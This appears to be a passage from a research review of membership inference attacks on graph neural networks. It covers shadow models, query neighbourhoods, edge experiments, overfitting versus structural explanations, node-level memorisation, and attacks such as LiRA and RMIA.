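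Olatunji and colleagues recommend GCN as a nearly universal shadow model. On Flickr and on a large graph of Reddit posts, an attacker who used it did about as well as one who knew the target's architecture. On the smaller Cora and Citeseer graphs, however, the attack on GraphSAGE became clearly weaker when the shadow model had a different architecture. SGC was less reliable than GCN, even though the two differ only in the non-linear step. Against GAT on Pubmed, though, an SGC shadow model worked better than a GAT one.

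Salem and colleagues were less successful when they attacked a neural network using a shadow model of a completely different kind, such as a random forest. They worked around this by training several kinds of model on the same shadow data and pooling their outputs to train the attack model. The graph architectures are much more alike. They all pass messages between neighbours and finish with a softmax, which probably explains why guessing the wrong one weakens the attack so little.

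Even so, a poorly matched shadow model can make a leaky target appear safer than it is. Khosla avoids this problem because the attacker already knows some nodes' membership and needs no shadow model. The attack model receives each node's score vector and loss, so it also gets the information about correctness that sorted scores discard. In 2025, Lassila and colleagues found that classifiers trained on the outputs of eight shadow models did no better than guessing on larger graphs such as Pubmed and Flickr.

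## How the result depends on the neighbourhood the attacker knows

An attacker who knows some of a person's contacts can include them in a query or leave them out, and the model will return different scores in each case. He et al. measured the effect of this choice by comparing three attacks on the same models. All three use a shadow model as described above and differ only in their queries.

- The 0-hop attack sends the node's features alone. A graph neural network needs a graph as input, so the attacker adds an edge from the node to itself.
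- The 2-hop attack sends the node with everything the attacker knows within two edges of it, including the other nodes' features and the edges among them.
- The combined attack sends both queries, and its classifier receives the two highest scores from each.

The combined attack requires no more knowledge than the 2-hop attack, since anyone who can send a node's neighbours can also leave them out.

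### Less knowledge, better results

Attackers who ignored the neighbours did better. The table gives the accuracy of the 0-hop and 2-hop attacks, where guessing would be right half the time:

| Dataset | GraphSAGE, 0-hop | GraphSAGE, 2-hop | GIN, 0-hop | GIN, 2-hop | GAT, 0-hop | GAT, 2-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.754 | 0.671 | 0.741 | 0.601 | 0.757 | 0.662 |
| Citeseer | 0.791 | 0.700 | 0.797 | 0.647 | 0.798 | 0.691 |
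| Cora-full | 0.754 | 0.723 | 0.748 | 0.617 | 0.728 | 0.639 |
| LastFM | 0.686 | 0.637 | 0.652 | 0.586 | 0.658 | 0.602 |

The 0-hop attack outperformed the 2-hop attack in all 12 cases, by an average of 9 percentage points. This is surprising because information about neighbours helps the model classify nodes. On Cora, GraphSAGE classified 79% of test papers correctly with 2-hop queries, compared with 68% for an ordinary neural network that used only the papers' own features.

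For GraphSAGE, He and colleagues found that both attacks identified a similar share of members, but the 2-hop attack was less accurate because it labelled more non-members as members. They suggest this happens because a non-member's neighbourhood may contain members, whose features then influence the non-member's scores. This fits the random, equal split into members and non-members, since about half of the neighbours in a typical 2-hop query would come from the other group.

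The same mixing affects queries about members, since many of a member's neighbours were absent from training. This may be why GIN showed the largest differences between the two attacks, up to 15 points on Citeseer. GIN sums the neighbours' vectors instead of averaging them, so if a node has twice as many neighbours in the query as in training, the total is about twice as large. He and colleagues did not test this explanation.

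The combined attack was the most accurate in most cases. For GAT on Citeseer, its accuracy was 0.825, compared with 0.798 for the 0-hop attack and 0.691 for the 2-hop attack. But for GraphSAGE, its lead over the 0-hop attack never exceeded 1.3 percentage points. He and colleagues conclude from the activity inside the combined classifier that it relies on whichever query indicates the right answer. The small gains suggest that it can't do this very often, and that an attacker who knows only a person's features would gain little from knowing the neighbourhood as well.

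### Changing the edges without changing the model

A 2-hop query differs from a 0-hop query in two ways: it includes neighbours, and some of them are neighbours the model did not have in training. To separate these effects, an experimenter has to keep the model fixed and change only the edges. Khosla (2026), in *How does Graph Structure Modulate Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks?*, an earlier version of the study of graph structure discussed above, did this with three sets of edges:

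- In the original split, members keep the edges they had in training and non-members keep their edges to other non-members. No edge joins a member to a non-member.
- With all edges, the query uses the full graph, including the edges between members and non-members.
- With no edges, the model receives only the node's features, as in a 0-hop query.

An invented example shows how the choice could affect an attack. Suppose each person has a single feature, which is higher if the model finds that person easier to classify. The model's confidence in the correct class is

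$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4m}}$$

where $m$ is half the person's own feature plus half the average of their neighbours' features. If the query has no edges, $m$ is just the person's own feature.

The attacker asks about two people. One is a member with a feature of 0.9, who has a neighbour from the training graph (0.7) and a neighbour from outside it (−0.2). The other is a non-member with a feature of 0.2, whose neighbours are another non-member (0.0) and a member (1.0). With the original split, $m$ for the member is 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.8, which gives a confidence of 0.961. With all edges, the neighbours' average falls to 0.25, so $m$ is 0.575 and the confidence is 0.909. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

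| Edges in the query | Member's confidence | Non-member's confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.973 | 0.690 | 0.28 |
| Original split | 0.961 | 0.599 | 0.36 |
| All | 0.909 | 0.802 | 0.11 |

When all edges are included, the non-member neighbour lowers the member's score a little, and the member neighbour raises the non-member's score a lot. This leaves a much smaller gap between the two scores in which to place a threshold. In the original split, each person has neighbours only from their own group, which moves the scores further apart than features alone would.

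The example also shows why an attacker can't solve the problem by trying every combination of neighbours and keeping the highest score. The member's highest score is still 0.973, from the query with no edges. But the non-member's highest score rises to 0.917 when the query includes only the member neighbour, so the two differ by 0.06.

### What happened on real graphs

Khosla tested GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT on Cora, Chameleon and Pubmed. The training graphs contained 10% or 50% of the nodes, chosen by random or snowball sampling. Snowball sampling began with ten random nodes from each class and followed at most three neighbours of each node. For each combination, Khosla drew five training graphs and trained three attack classifiers on each.

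The table gives the average membership advantage when 10% of the nodes were in the training set. The attacker already knew the status of 80% of the members and 80% of the non-members, and had to classify the rest.

| Dataset and model | Random: original split | Random: all edges | Random: no edges | Snowball: original split | Snowball: all edges | Snowball: no edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
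| Cora, GCN | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Cora, GraphSAGE | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Cora, GAT | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Chameleon, GCN | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Chameleon, GraphSAGE | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Chameleon, GAT | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Pubmed, GCN | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
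| Pubmed, GraphSAGE | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Pubmed, GAT | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The original split gave the highest advantage in 17 of these 18 comparisons. Across all 36 comparisons, including those with larger training graphs, it was highest in 34, and both exceptions involved GCNs trained on snowball samples of Pubmed.

There is less agreement on which edges give the lowest advantage. Khosla wrote in the early version of the study that using all edges gave the lowest advantage for most models and datasets. The published version calls the effect "setting-dependent", which fits the results better. Using all edges gave the lowest advantage in 13 of the 18 comparisons with random sampling, but in only 4 of the 18 with snowball sampling. In the remaining comparisons, using no edges gave the lowest advantage.

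The advantage can be much lower with all edges than with the original split. For GCN on Chameleon with random sampling, it falls from 0.85 to 0.21. The extra edges reduce the model's accuracy on its training nodes from 95% to 57%, while its accuracy on other nodes rises slightly, from 37% to 40%. Most linked articles in Chameleon have different labels, so the new neighbours often pull a training node's scores towards the wrong class.

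On Cora, the new neighbours mostly share the node's label, and GCN's accuracy on members falls only from 99% to 96%, but the advantage drops from 0.88 to 0.35. Extra edges can therefore make members harder to identify even when the model still classifies nearly all of them correctly. Removing all edges in the same experiment widened the performance gap from 21% to 37% but reduced the advantage from 0.88 to 0.75, so the gap, which is the usual explanation for why these attacks work, can't account for the results without edges either.

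An attacker who has the full graph of Cora can ignore it and send only the features, which gives an advantage of 0.75 instead of 0.35. These results therefore don't show that people are safer when the attacker knows more about their contacts. The lower figure applies to an attacker who always sends every edge they know. It could also apply to a service that accepts only a person's name and looks up the contacts itself, because the attacker then can't choose which edges to use.

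### How much the known memberships matter

An attacker who knows 80% of the answers is hardly realistic, so Khosla repeated the experiments with 50%, 20% and 10%. For GCN on Cora, with 10% of the nodes sampled at random for training, the results were:

| Share of memberships known | Original split | All edges | No edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
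| 50% | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| 80% | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The three columns rank in the same order in every row, and Khosla found few exceptions elsewhere. In the first row, an attacker who knows only about 27 members and 244 non-members, and none of the edges, has an advantage of 0.63. Most outsiders would know less than this attacker does.

The increase from top to bottom slightly exaggerates how much the extra knowledge helps. Khosla reports the advantage at the best threshold, and with few nodes left to test, even random scores produce a positive advantage at some threshold. In the last row, only about 54 members remain, and random scores would give an average advantage of roughly 0.09. For GCN on Pubmed with half the nodes in training and all edges in the query, the reported advantage rises from 0.008 to 0.020 as the attacker learns more memberships. Random scores would produce almost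 the same increase, so those results are no better than guessing.

### GraphSAGE and Pubmed

GraphSAGE is less sensitive to added edges than GCN and GAT. On Chameleon with random sampling, moving from the original split to all edges reduced the attack's advantage from 0.95 to 0.73 on GraphSAGE and from 0.94 to 0.22 on GAT. Khosla suggests this is because GraphSAGE keeps the node's own vector separate from the average of its neighbours. GCN and GAT blend the two, so unfamiliar neighbours can more easily outweigh what the model learned about the node itself.

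The results support this idea. With random sampling, the attacker's advantage was lowest when it knew all edges in every test of GCN and GAT, but in only one of six tests of GraphSAGE. In the other five, it was lowest when the attacker knew no edges. GraphSAGE still leaked most in the original split, so its output depends on a node's neighbours even though it keeps the node's own vector separate. With a snowball sample of 10% of Cora's nodes, GraphSAGE's confidence in the correct class separated members from non-members more clearly in the original split than with all edges or no edges.

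On Pubmed, the sampling method mattered more than the edges in some experiments. With half the nodes in training and the original split, the attacker's advantage against GraphSAGE was 0.06 for random samples and 0.45 for snowball samples. The advantage rose from 0.05 to 0.22 against GAT and from 0.04 to 0.20 against GCN. Across all datasets and query types, snowball sampling gave the higher advantage in 39 of 54 comparisons when the attacker knew 80% of memberships.

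Khosla's likely explanation is that snowball samples stay within a few regions of the graph. The model would then train repeatedly on similar neighbourhoods and behave differently on nodes from those regions than on other nodes. That would make snowball sampling itself a privacy risk.

However, part of the effect may come from snowball sampling's bias towards well-connected nodes. If the scores reflect how well connected a node is, a classifier trained on hundreds or thousands of known memberships could use that to identify members. This seems to explain the strangest result on Pubmed. With half the nodes in a snowball sample, GCN's advantage was 0.20 in the original split but 0.33 with all edges, although the model was almost equally accurate on members and non-members. GraphSAGE and GAT had an advantage of only 0.09 with all edges.

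This could be because GCN scores can carry information about how well connected a node is. GraphSAGE and GAT average the neighbours' vectors, which largely hides the number of neighbours. In a GCN, the weights do not add up to one, and their total tends to be larger for a node with many more edges than its neighbours have. If this explanation is right, the attack has partly detected well-connected papers, and it might have worked almost as well on a GCN trained on other nodes, a comparison Khosla did not run.

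### Reconciling the two sets of results

The 2-hop queries of He and colleagues include both members and non-members, so they correspond to Khosla's queries with all edges. Neither tests what happens when the attacker knows a node's training neighbourhood. The finding that 0-hop queries leak more than 2-hop queries therefore shows that an attacker can lose more from including the wrong neighbours than they gain from including the right ones, not that neighbours are useless to them.

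The training graph affects how often features alone are the better choice. He and colleagues trained on a random quarter of Cora, which must have left roughly a third or more of the members with no neighbours. A 0-hop query for one of these papers matches the training input exactly, while a 2-hop query may add neighbours that the training input lacked.

In Khosla's experiments with random sampling, the attack did better with no edges than with all edges in 13 of 18 comparisons. With snowball sampling, which keeps members connected to each other, it did better with all edges in 14 of 18. Many real studies recruit people through their contacts, so the advice to ignore a node's neighbours may result from how researchers usually split benchmark graphs.

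The two papers' results for GraphSAGE still conflict. He and colleagues found that features alone worked better on all four of their datasets, whereas Khosla, using random sampling, found the opposite in five of six comparisons. Differences between the attacks could explain this. A classifier that receives only the highest scores could mistake a non-member with a confident but wrong prediction for a member, but Khosla's would not, because it also receives the loss. Nobody has tested this by running both attacks on the same models.

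Adding edges does not make a weak attack effective either. Lassila and colleagues found that some classifiers did no better than guessing on larger graphs, including one that combined 0-hop queries with 2-hop queries from which half of the edges had been randomly dropped.

### Who could know the training edges?

The most damaging query in Khosla's experiments is also the hardest for an outsider to construct. As with Ana and Chloe, the attacker would have to know which of the people around the target were members. They would also have to decide which of the target's edges to cut, and the right choice depends on whether the target was a member, which is what they are trying to find out.

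An attacker might instead have a list of the edges used in training. Everyone on that list was in the training data, so attacking the model could help only to identify members who had no training edges.

In the case of the two towns with no contact, an attacker would have the right edges, but the 10% of memberships that Khosla's weakest attacker knows would already reveal the membership of everyone connected to those people. The results for the original split are best understood as a measure of how differently the model responds to familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A hospital can calculate this measure for its own model because it knows which contacts it used, but it would be a mistake to present it as a typical outsider's success rate.

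It is also uncertain how much the exact neighbourhood helps an attacker who has to rely on a shadow model. Olatunji and colleagues found that when members and non-members were unconnected, the attack was about as successful on Cora and Citeseer as when the attacker had the whole graph, where neighbourhoods were mixed. On Flickr it was less successful. They had expected the attack to be much easier without mixed neighbourhoods. On a large Reddit graph that also had no mixed neighbourhoods, the attack had a precision of 0.81 against GCN but was close to guessing against GAT and GraphSAGE.

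These results seem at odds with the large advantages that Khosla found for the original split. One difference is that Khosla's attacker learns from the target model itself, while the attacker of Olatunji and colleagues relies on a shadow model responding to edges as the target does. Their attack also used only the scores, not the loss.

Partial knowledge of the neighbourhood is more realistic than complete knowledge. In Khosla's example of contact tracing, an attacker with records of the wider population might know who met whom, but not which of those contacts the investigators followed. Xinlei He and colleagues allow the neighbourhood in a 2-hop query to be incomplete, but they did not measure how accuracy changes as edges go missing, and they left queries that use only immediate neighbours to future work. Research on inferring edges has examined partial neighbourhoods more closely.

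An attacker who has the full graph but does not know which neighbours were in training can consider many possible sets of members, rather than a single guess, and average the results. Lassila and colleagues designed an attack that does this.

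## Why training nodes can be recognised

Membership attacks work only if a model behaves differently on the nodes it trained on than on other nodes. The usual explanation is overfitting, where a model learns details of its training nodes that don't help it with new ones. Olatunji and colleagues argue instead that graph neural networks reveal membership mainly because they encode the structure of the graph, so a model can generalise well and still expose its members. The cause matters in practice because, if it were only overfitting, a hospital could judge the risk by comparing its model's accuracy on training and test patients, which it already measures.

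### The case for overfitting

He et al. found that attacks were more accurate where the performance gap was larger. With 2-hop queries against GraphSAGE, the attack correctly classified 63.7% of nodes on LastFM, where the gap was 0.164, and 70.0% on Citeseer, where it was 0.261.

Some connection between the performance gap and membership inference is unavoidable. Suppose an attacker knows every node's true label and calls a node a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. The true positive rate is then the training accuracy and the false positive rate is the test accuracy, so the membership advantage equals the performance gap. On Citeseer, this attacker has an advantage of 0.261, whatever caused the gap.

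The performance gap is the minimum advantage that an attacker with labels can achieve. The attack that He and colleagues used exceeded this minimum, although it does not need labels. With equal numbers of members and non-members, its accuracy corresponds to an advantage of 0.40 on Citeseer and 0.27 on LastFM.

The attacker's extra advantage comes from the model's confidence. Training keeps raising the score of a node's correct class even after the model classifies the node correctly, say from 0.7 to 0.99. This doesn't change the model's accuracy, but it makes the node easier to recognise as a training node.

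A correlation across datasets is weak evidence about causes, because LastFM and Citeseer also differ in their features, classes and edges. An experiment that varies overfitting on a single graph is more informative.

### Overfitting models on purpose

Olatunji and colleagues ran such an experiment on Flickr. They trained four models until the training loss reached zero or the performance gap became large. Compared with normal training, the attack's precision and recall fell for every model except GAT. The results for the overfitted models were:

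| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack precision | Attack recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| GAT | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| SGC | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

The proposed explanation is that the overfitted models gave high confidence scores to members and non-members alike. GCN and SGC gave most nodes in both groups a top score above 0.8. The attack received only the scores, so it could not distinguish confident correct predictions from confident wrong ones.

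This explains why overfitting made members harder to find for an attacker without labels, but it doesn't show that the overfitted models leaked less. GCN classified 70% of its training nodes correctly, but only 13% of the others. An attacker who knew the labels, and whose queries used the same edges as these accuracy measurements, could flag the correctly classified nodes as members and get an advantage of 0.57. The precision and recall in the table imply that the attack without labels had an advantage of only about 0.29, assuming equal numbers of members and non-members. For GraphSAGE, the advantage would be 0.66 with labels, compared with 0.12 without them.

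GAT is the main problem for the overfitting account. It had by far the smallest generalisation gap, 0.11, yet the attack on it was the most precise, with an implied advantage of about 0.46. This supports the claim that a model can generalise and still leak membership information. The evidence is somewhat weak, though, because GAT's test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 across data splits, so some of the GAT models may have generalised badly.

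The paper's explanation of the differences between architectures is less convincing. Olatunji and colleagues write that GraphSAGE generalises better than GAT and therefore leaks less, but in their own table GraphSAGE has a test accuracy of 0.24 and GAT 0.50. They also say that the attack was more precise against GAT and GraphSAGE because fewer non-members got high top scores, but the attack's precision was lowest against GraphSAGE among the four architectures.

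### What the performance gap misses

Khosla's experiments with different edges in the query are also relevant to the dispute. The table compares the accuracy difference with the membership advantage for GCN on Cora with random sampling, when the attacker knew 10% of the memberships. The accuracy difference is training accuracy minus test accuracy, which is also the advantage of an attacker who guesses that every correctly classified node is a training node and every other node is not.

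| Share of nodes in training | Edges in the query | Accuracy difference | Membership advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Original split | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 10% | All edges | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 10% | No edges | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 50% | Original split | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 50% | All edges | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 50% | No edges | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Khosla concludes that the performance gap is "an incomplete proxy" for membership inference risk, because removing the edges can widen the gap while lowering the attacker's advantage. This happens when 10% of the nodes are used for training.

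Someone who favours the overfitting account could reply that the wider gap isn't overfitting. The model is the same and its accuracy on members stays at 99%, but its accuracy on other papers falls from 78% to 62% because it no longer has the neighbours that helped to classify them. Measured this way, the gap partly reflects how much the model relies on edges.

The original split may also make the attack look stronger than it is. When a random 10% of Cora is in training, most members have no edges left, while non-members keep about 90% of theirs, so the attack could partly be detecting which nodes had no neighbours in the query. With half the nodes in training, both groups keep about the same number of edges, and removing edges lowers GCN's advantage only from 0.27 to 0.24.

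This objection doesn't hold for GraphSAGE, however. With half the nodes in training, removing the edges hardly changes its accuracy difference, which goes from 0.22 to 0.20, but cuts the advantage by more than half, from 0.48 to 0.21, so Khosla's conclusion stands.

The overfitting account is only partly right. A large gap between training and test accuracy proves that a model leaks membership to anyone who knows the labels and can send the right queries. But a small gap doesn't prove that the hospital's model is safe, because training can change a node's confidence scores without changing whether the model classifies it correctly, and the change may be visible only when the query resembles the training input.

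### How much of the leakage is structural?

Olatunji and colleagues found that GAT was the most robust of their four architectures in normal training. The attack did 32% worse against GAT than against GCN on Flickr, and 9% worse on Cora. They attribute this to the attention weights that GAT learns from the class labels, which distort the graph it encodes, whereas GCN and SGC build the actual graph into the model.

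The evidence is better for GraphSAGE, which trains on a sample of each node's neighbours. Reducing the sample from 25 neighbours in one layer and 10 in the other to 5 in each lowered the attack's AUC on both Cora and Flickr. The proposed explanation is that a model trained on a noisy sample encodes less of the graph, so neighbouring nodes' scores become less alike. On Flickr, the attack tended to give neighbours the same membership label even though it received no edges, which suggests it was using this similarity.

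But structure can't be the main cause everywhere. Of the three citation networks, the attack worked best on Citeseer, which has the fewest edges. It still worked about as well when Olatunji and colleagues separated members from non-members, even though the average training node in Citeseer then had 0.41 edges, which means at least 59% of the training nodes had no neighbours.

The paper explains the Citeseer result by the number of features. Citeseer has 3,703, compared with 1,433 for Cora and 500 for Pubmed. More features mean more weights in the first layer, so the model can memorise more. This explanation is much closer to one based on overfitting than to one based on graph structure.

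### Which nodes are most exposed

An average over all nodes can hide large differences between people. He and colleagues grouped nodes by three properties and measured the attack's AUC on GraphSAGE within each group:

| Property | Dataset and query | AUC, lowest group | AUC, highest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of edges | Cora, 0-hop | 0.849 | 0.775 |
| Density of the subgraph within two edges | Cora-full, 0-hop | 0.799 | 0.867 |
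| Feature similarity to nodes in that subgraph | Citeseer, 2-hop | 0.657 | 0.829 |

Nodes with few edges are more exposed to membership inference, and so are nodes in dense subgraphs. He et al. attribute the first effect to a node's own features having more influence on its vector when it has fewer neighbours. In a dense subgraph, they argue, a node's features enter the calculation more often during training, so the model memorises more about it.

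These explanations conflict. A node with many neighbours also participates in training more often, because each neighbour aggregates its features. If participation were what mattered, well-connected nodes would be more exposed, but they are less exposed.

The two findings may not conflict, because of how density is calculated. Density is the share of possible edges that exist. If Ana has met only Ben, and Ben has met nobody else, their subgraph has two nodes and the one possible edge, so its density is 1. If someone has 20 contacts who have met nobody else, the subgraph has 21 nodes and 20 of 210 possible edges, so its density is about 0.10. High density can simply mean having few contacts, in which case the two findings are largely the same. Comparing nodes with the same number of edges but different densities would settle this, but He and colleagues do not report that comparison.

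The result for feature similarity may have the same origin. He and colleagues average the similarity between a node and every node in its subgraph, which they define as including the node itself. Taken literally, this gives a node with no neighbours a similarity of 1, which puts it in the highest group. Many nodes would have no neighbours, because a random half of Citeseer keeps only about 1.4 edges per paper. This would also explain why the 2-hop attack did so well in that group, because a 2-hop query for a node without neighbours contains only the node's own features, like the 0-hop query that generally worked better.

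If isolation exposes a node, dilution is only one possible reason. A 0-hop query matches the training input only for members that had no neighbours, so some of the difference on Cora could come from the choice of query rather than from how much the model memorised.

Tanahashi's (2026) master's thesis, *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning for Utility-Privacy Trade-off Navigation in Graph Neural Networks*, also found that structural isolation predicted how vulnerable a node was, as did having features unlike those of other nodes in its class. The effect of having neighbours from other classes varied between datasets. The finding about features doesn't necessarily contradict He and colleagues, who compared each node with its surroundings rather than its class. In a citation network, for example, a paper can resemble the few papers it cites but differ from most others on its subject.

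Yıldırım and Khosla trained 1,000 models on different samples of Cora and estimated the risk to individual nodes. The nodes that the model exposed most tended to have a low prior probability of being in the sample. Under snowball sampling, these are likely to be nodes with few edges, so isolated people's lower chance of being sampled partly offsets their greater exposure.

For GCN with a quarter of the nodes in training, by one estimate, a model's output could be up to about 60,000 times as likely if a node was a member as if it was not. With the prior included, the estimated limit on the odds of membership was about 450 to 1, which would be near certainty. Both numbers are extrapolations, because 1,000 models are too few to observe a ratio of 60,000 directly.

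### Memorising the exceptions

Jamadandi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Graph Neural Networks*, measured memorisation for each node separately. Their score for node $v$ with label $y$ is

$$\mathcal{M}(v) = \Pr[f(v) = y] - \Pr[g(v) = y]$$

where $f$ is a model trained with $v$ in its labelled training set and $g$ is one trained without it, each averaged over repeated training. If the model gets a node right 90% of the time after training on it and 30% of the time otherwise, the score is 0.6. They count a node as memorised if its score exceeds 0.5. Retraining for every node would take too long, so they swap out a quarter of the training nodes at once.

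Over all training nodes, the first term of this score averages to the training accuracy. For independent records, the second term averages to the accuracy on new data, so the average score equals the performance gap. On a graph, the two are only approximately equal, because leaving out one node can also affect its neighbours. A small average can hide a minority of badly exposed nodes. For GCN on Cora, the average score was only 0.10, but the model had memorised 9.7% of the nodes tested.

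GCN memorised fewer nodes in graphs with higher homophily, the share of edges that join nodes with the same label. Jamadandi and colleagues varied this share in synthetic graphs with node features from Cora. GCN memorised 84% of the tested nodes when no edges joined nodes with the same label, 46% when half did, and none when all did. An attack that compares a node's score with scores from models trained with and without that node had an AUC of 0.936 at zero homophily and 0.538 at full homophily. Real graphs followed the same pattern, with GCN memorising 53% of the tested nodes in Chameleon, which has low homophily.

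One explanation for why training nodes can be recognised is that the model relies on the graph's edges. One study tracked which pairs of nodes the model treated as similar during training. Two nodes counted as similar if adjusting the weights for one also changed the model's output for the other. These pairs increasingly matched the graph's edges, even when the edges joined nodes with different labels. When the labels differ, a node's neighbours push the model towards the wrong answer, and it can reduce its training loss only by learning those nodes' labels one by one. On this account, misleading edges are one cause of overfitting, so the structural explanation and the overfitting explanation are compatible.

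The same reasoning helps identify the nodes at risk within a graph. For each node, Jamadandi and colleagues found the three training nodes with the most similar features and calculated the share that had a different label. On Cora, this share averaged 80% for memorised nodes and 58% for the rest. On Citeseer, the averages were 80% and 62%. The memorised nodes look as if they belong to another class, which agrees with Tanahashi's findings. The measure is less useful on Actor, a graph with low homophily, because nearly every node there has a different label from its closest matches. The averages on Actor were 78% and 76%.

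Attention gave no protection in these tests: GATv2, a revised version of the attention-based GAT, memorised 17% of the tested nodes in Cora, compared with about 10% for both GCN and GraphSAGE. On Citeseer, the rates for the three models were within about four percentage points of each other. The robustness that Olatunji and colleagues observed in GAT may therefore depend on the dataset and the attack, and choosing GAT for privacy reasons alone would be risky.

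## Comparing a node's loss with its expected loss

Average accuracy understates the success of an attacker who can seriously harm the few nodes a model has memorised but does little better than guessing about the rest. Suppose a model's training data included 10,000 people from a population of a million. An attacker with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30% flags 7,000 members and 297,000 non-members, so only about 2% of the people flagged are members. A second attacker, with rates of 5% and 0.1%, flags 500 members and 990 non-members, so about a third are members. Yet in an experiment with equal numbers of members and non-members, the first attacker would be right 70% of the time and the second only 52%.

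Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argued that researchers should instead report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. They tested the simplest attack, which calls a record a member if its loss is low, on a model that classifies small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The attack was right 60% of the time, but only 48% of the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss were members, which is slightly worse than guessing. None of the 1% with the highest loss were members. The attacker could therefore confidently identify non-members, but not a single member. The AUC has a similar weakness, because it gives as much weight to false positive rates above 50%, where no claim that a record is a member would be credible, as to those below.

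### Judging each node by its own standard

A low loss may only mean that a record is easy to classify. A loss of 0.3 is unremarkable for a patient with textbook symptoms, but it suggests that a patient whom most models misclassify was in the training data. The attacker can estimate the expected loss for a person by training shadow models and querying them about that person. This gives each person a separate standard, whereas the older pipeline uses shadow models to produce training examples for a single classifier that is applied to everyone.

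Carlini and colleagues built the Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, on this idea:

1. Train many shadow models, each on a random half of the available records, so that half of the models have trained on any given record.
2. Query each shadow model about the target record, note the probability $p$ it gives to the correct class, and convert it to $\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
3. Fit one bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) to the values from the models that trained on the record, and another to the values from the models that did not.
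4. Query the target model, convert its probability in the same way, and divide the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second.

The attacker converts the probabilities because they pile up near 0 and 1 and don't follow a bell curve. The conversion stretches out the ends of the scale, so that 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 2.2 and 0.99 becomes 4.6. For CIFAR-10, the converted values roughly followed a bell curve. If the attacker assumes this shape, they have to estimate only a mean and a variance for each curve.

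Suppose the shadow models that trained on Ana give values with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the others give values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The target model gives Ana's correct class a probability of 0.9, or 2.2 after conversion. At 2.2, the curve for the models that trained on Ana is about 3.2 times as high as the curve for the others, so the evidence favours membership.

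With 256 shadow models, LiRA found 8.4% of the CIFAR-10 members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the classifier attack of Shokri and colleagues found 0.3% at the same rate. Their average accuracies were much closer, at 63.8% and 59.6%.

This version of LiRA is online, meaning some shadow models train on the target record. In the offline version, none do, so the attacker can train them before choosing a target. The attacker then asks how unusual the target model's value would be among models that never trained on the record. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, the offline attack found at most 20% fewer members than the online attack at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

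LiRA needs many shadow models, because an attacker with only a handful has to fit each curve to a few points. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) introduces RMIA, an alternative for attackers who can train only a few. The attacker divides the target model's probability for Ana's correct class by the shadow models' average probability for it, which might give a ratio of 2.2. The attacker then calculates the same ratio for many other people. Ana's score is the share of them for whom her ratio is at least $\gamma$ times theirs, where $\gamma$ is a factor the attacker chooses. With $\gamma = 1$, the score is her rank among them. If the target model is more confident than the shadow models about everyone, the other people's ratios are high too, so Ana's high ratio doesn't by itself give her a high score. On CIFAR-100, with a single shadow model,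 RMIA's AUC was at least 25% higher than LiRA's.

### The best possible attack on a node

In *White-box vs Black-box* (2019), Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues derived the best possible attack for records without edges. Under a few assumptions about the distribution of a trained model's weights, this attack depends only on the loss, so reading the weights gives an attacker no advantage over calculating the loss from the model's outputs. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) cites this result as a reason to study only black-box attacks. In 2025, Lassila and colleagues extended the attack to nodes in a graph.

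Their derivation treats the trained model as a random draw, in which weights with a lower total training loss are more likely, in proportion to $e^{-\text{total loss}}$. Suppose for now that the attacker knows the membership of every node except the target, $v$. The attacker can then compare the total loss with $v$ in the training data and the total loss without it. Nodes too far away to receive messages from $v$ contribute equally to both totals and cancel out. The calculation has four steps:

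1. Take the target's own loss, $\ell_v$. If $v$ was a member, training pushed this loss down.
2. Add the change that $v$'s presence makes to the losses of members within $L$ edges, where $L$ is the number of layers. This gives

$$S = \ell_v + \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}_L(v)} m_u\left(\ell_u^{\text{with } v} - \ell_u^{\text{without } v}\right)$$

where $m_u$ is 1 if $u$ is a member and 0 otherwise.

3. Calculate $S$ for other models that the same training procedure could have produced, and average $e^{-S}$ over them. If $v$ is easy for all of these models, the average is high, and a low loss from the target model is weak evidence.
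4. Include the prior probability of membership, $\lambda$.

The result is

$$\Pr(v \text{ is a member}) = \sigma\left(-S_{\text{target}} - \log\left(\text{average of } e^{-S_{\text{shadow}}}\right) + \log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\right)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the total into a probability.

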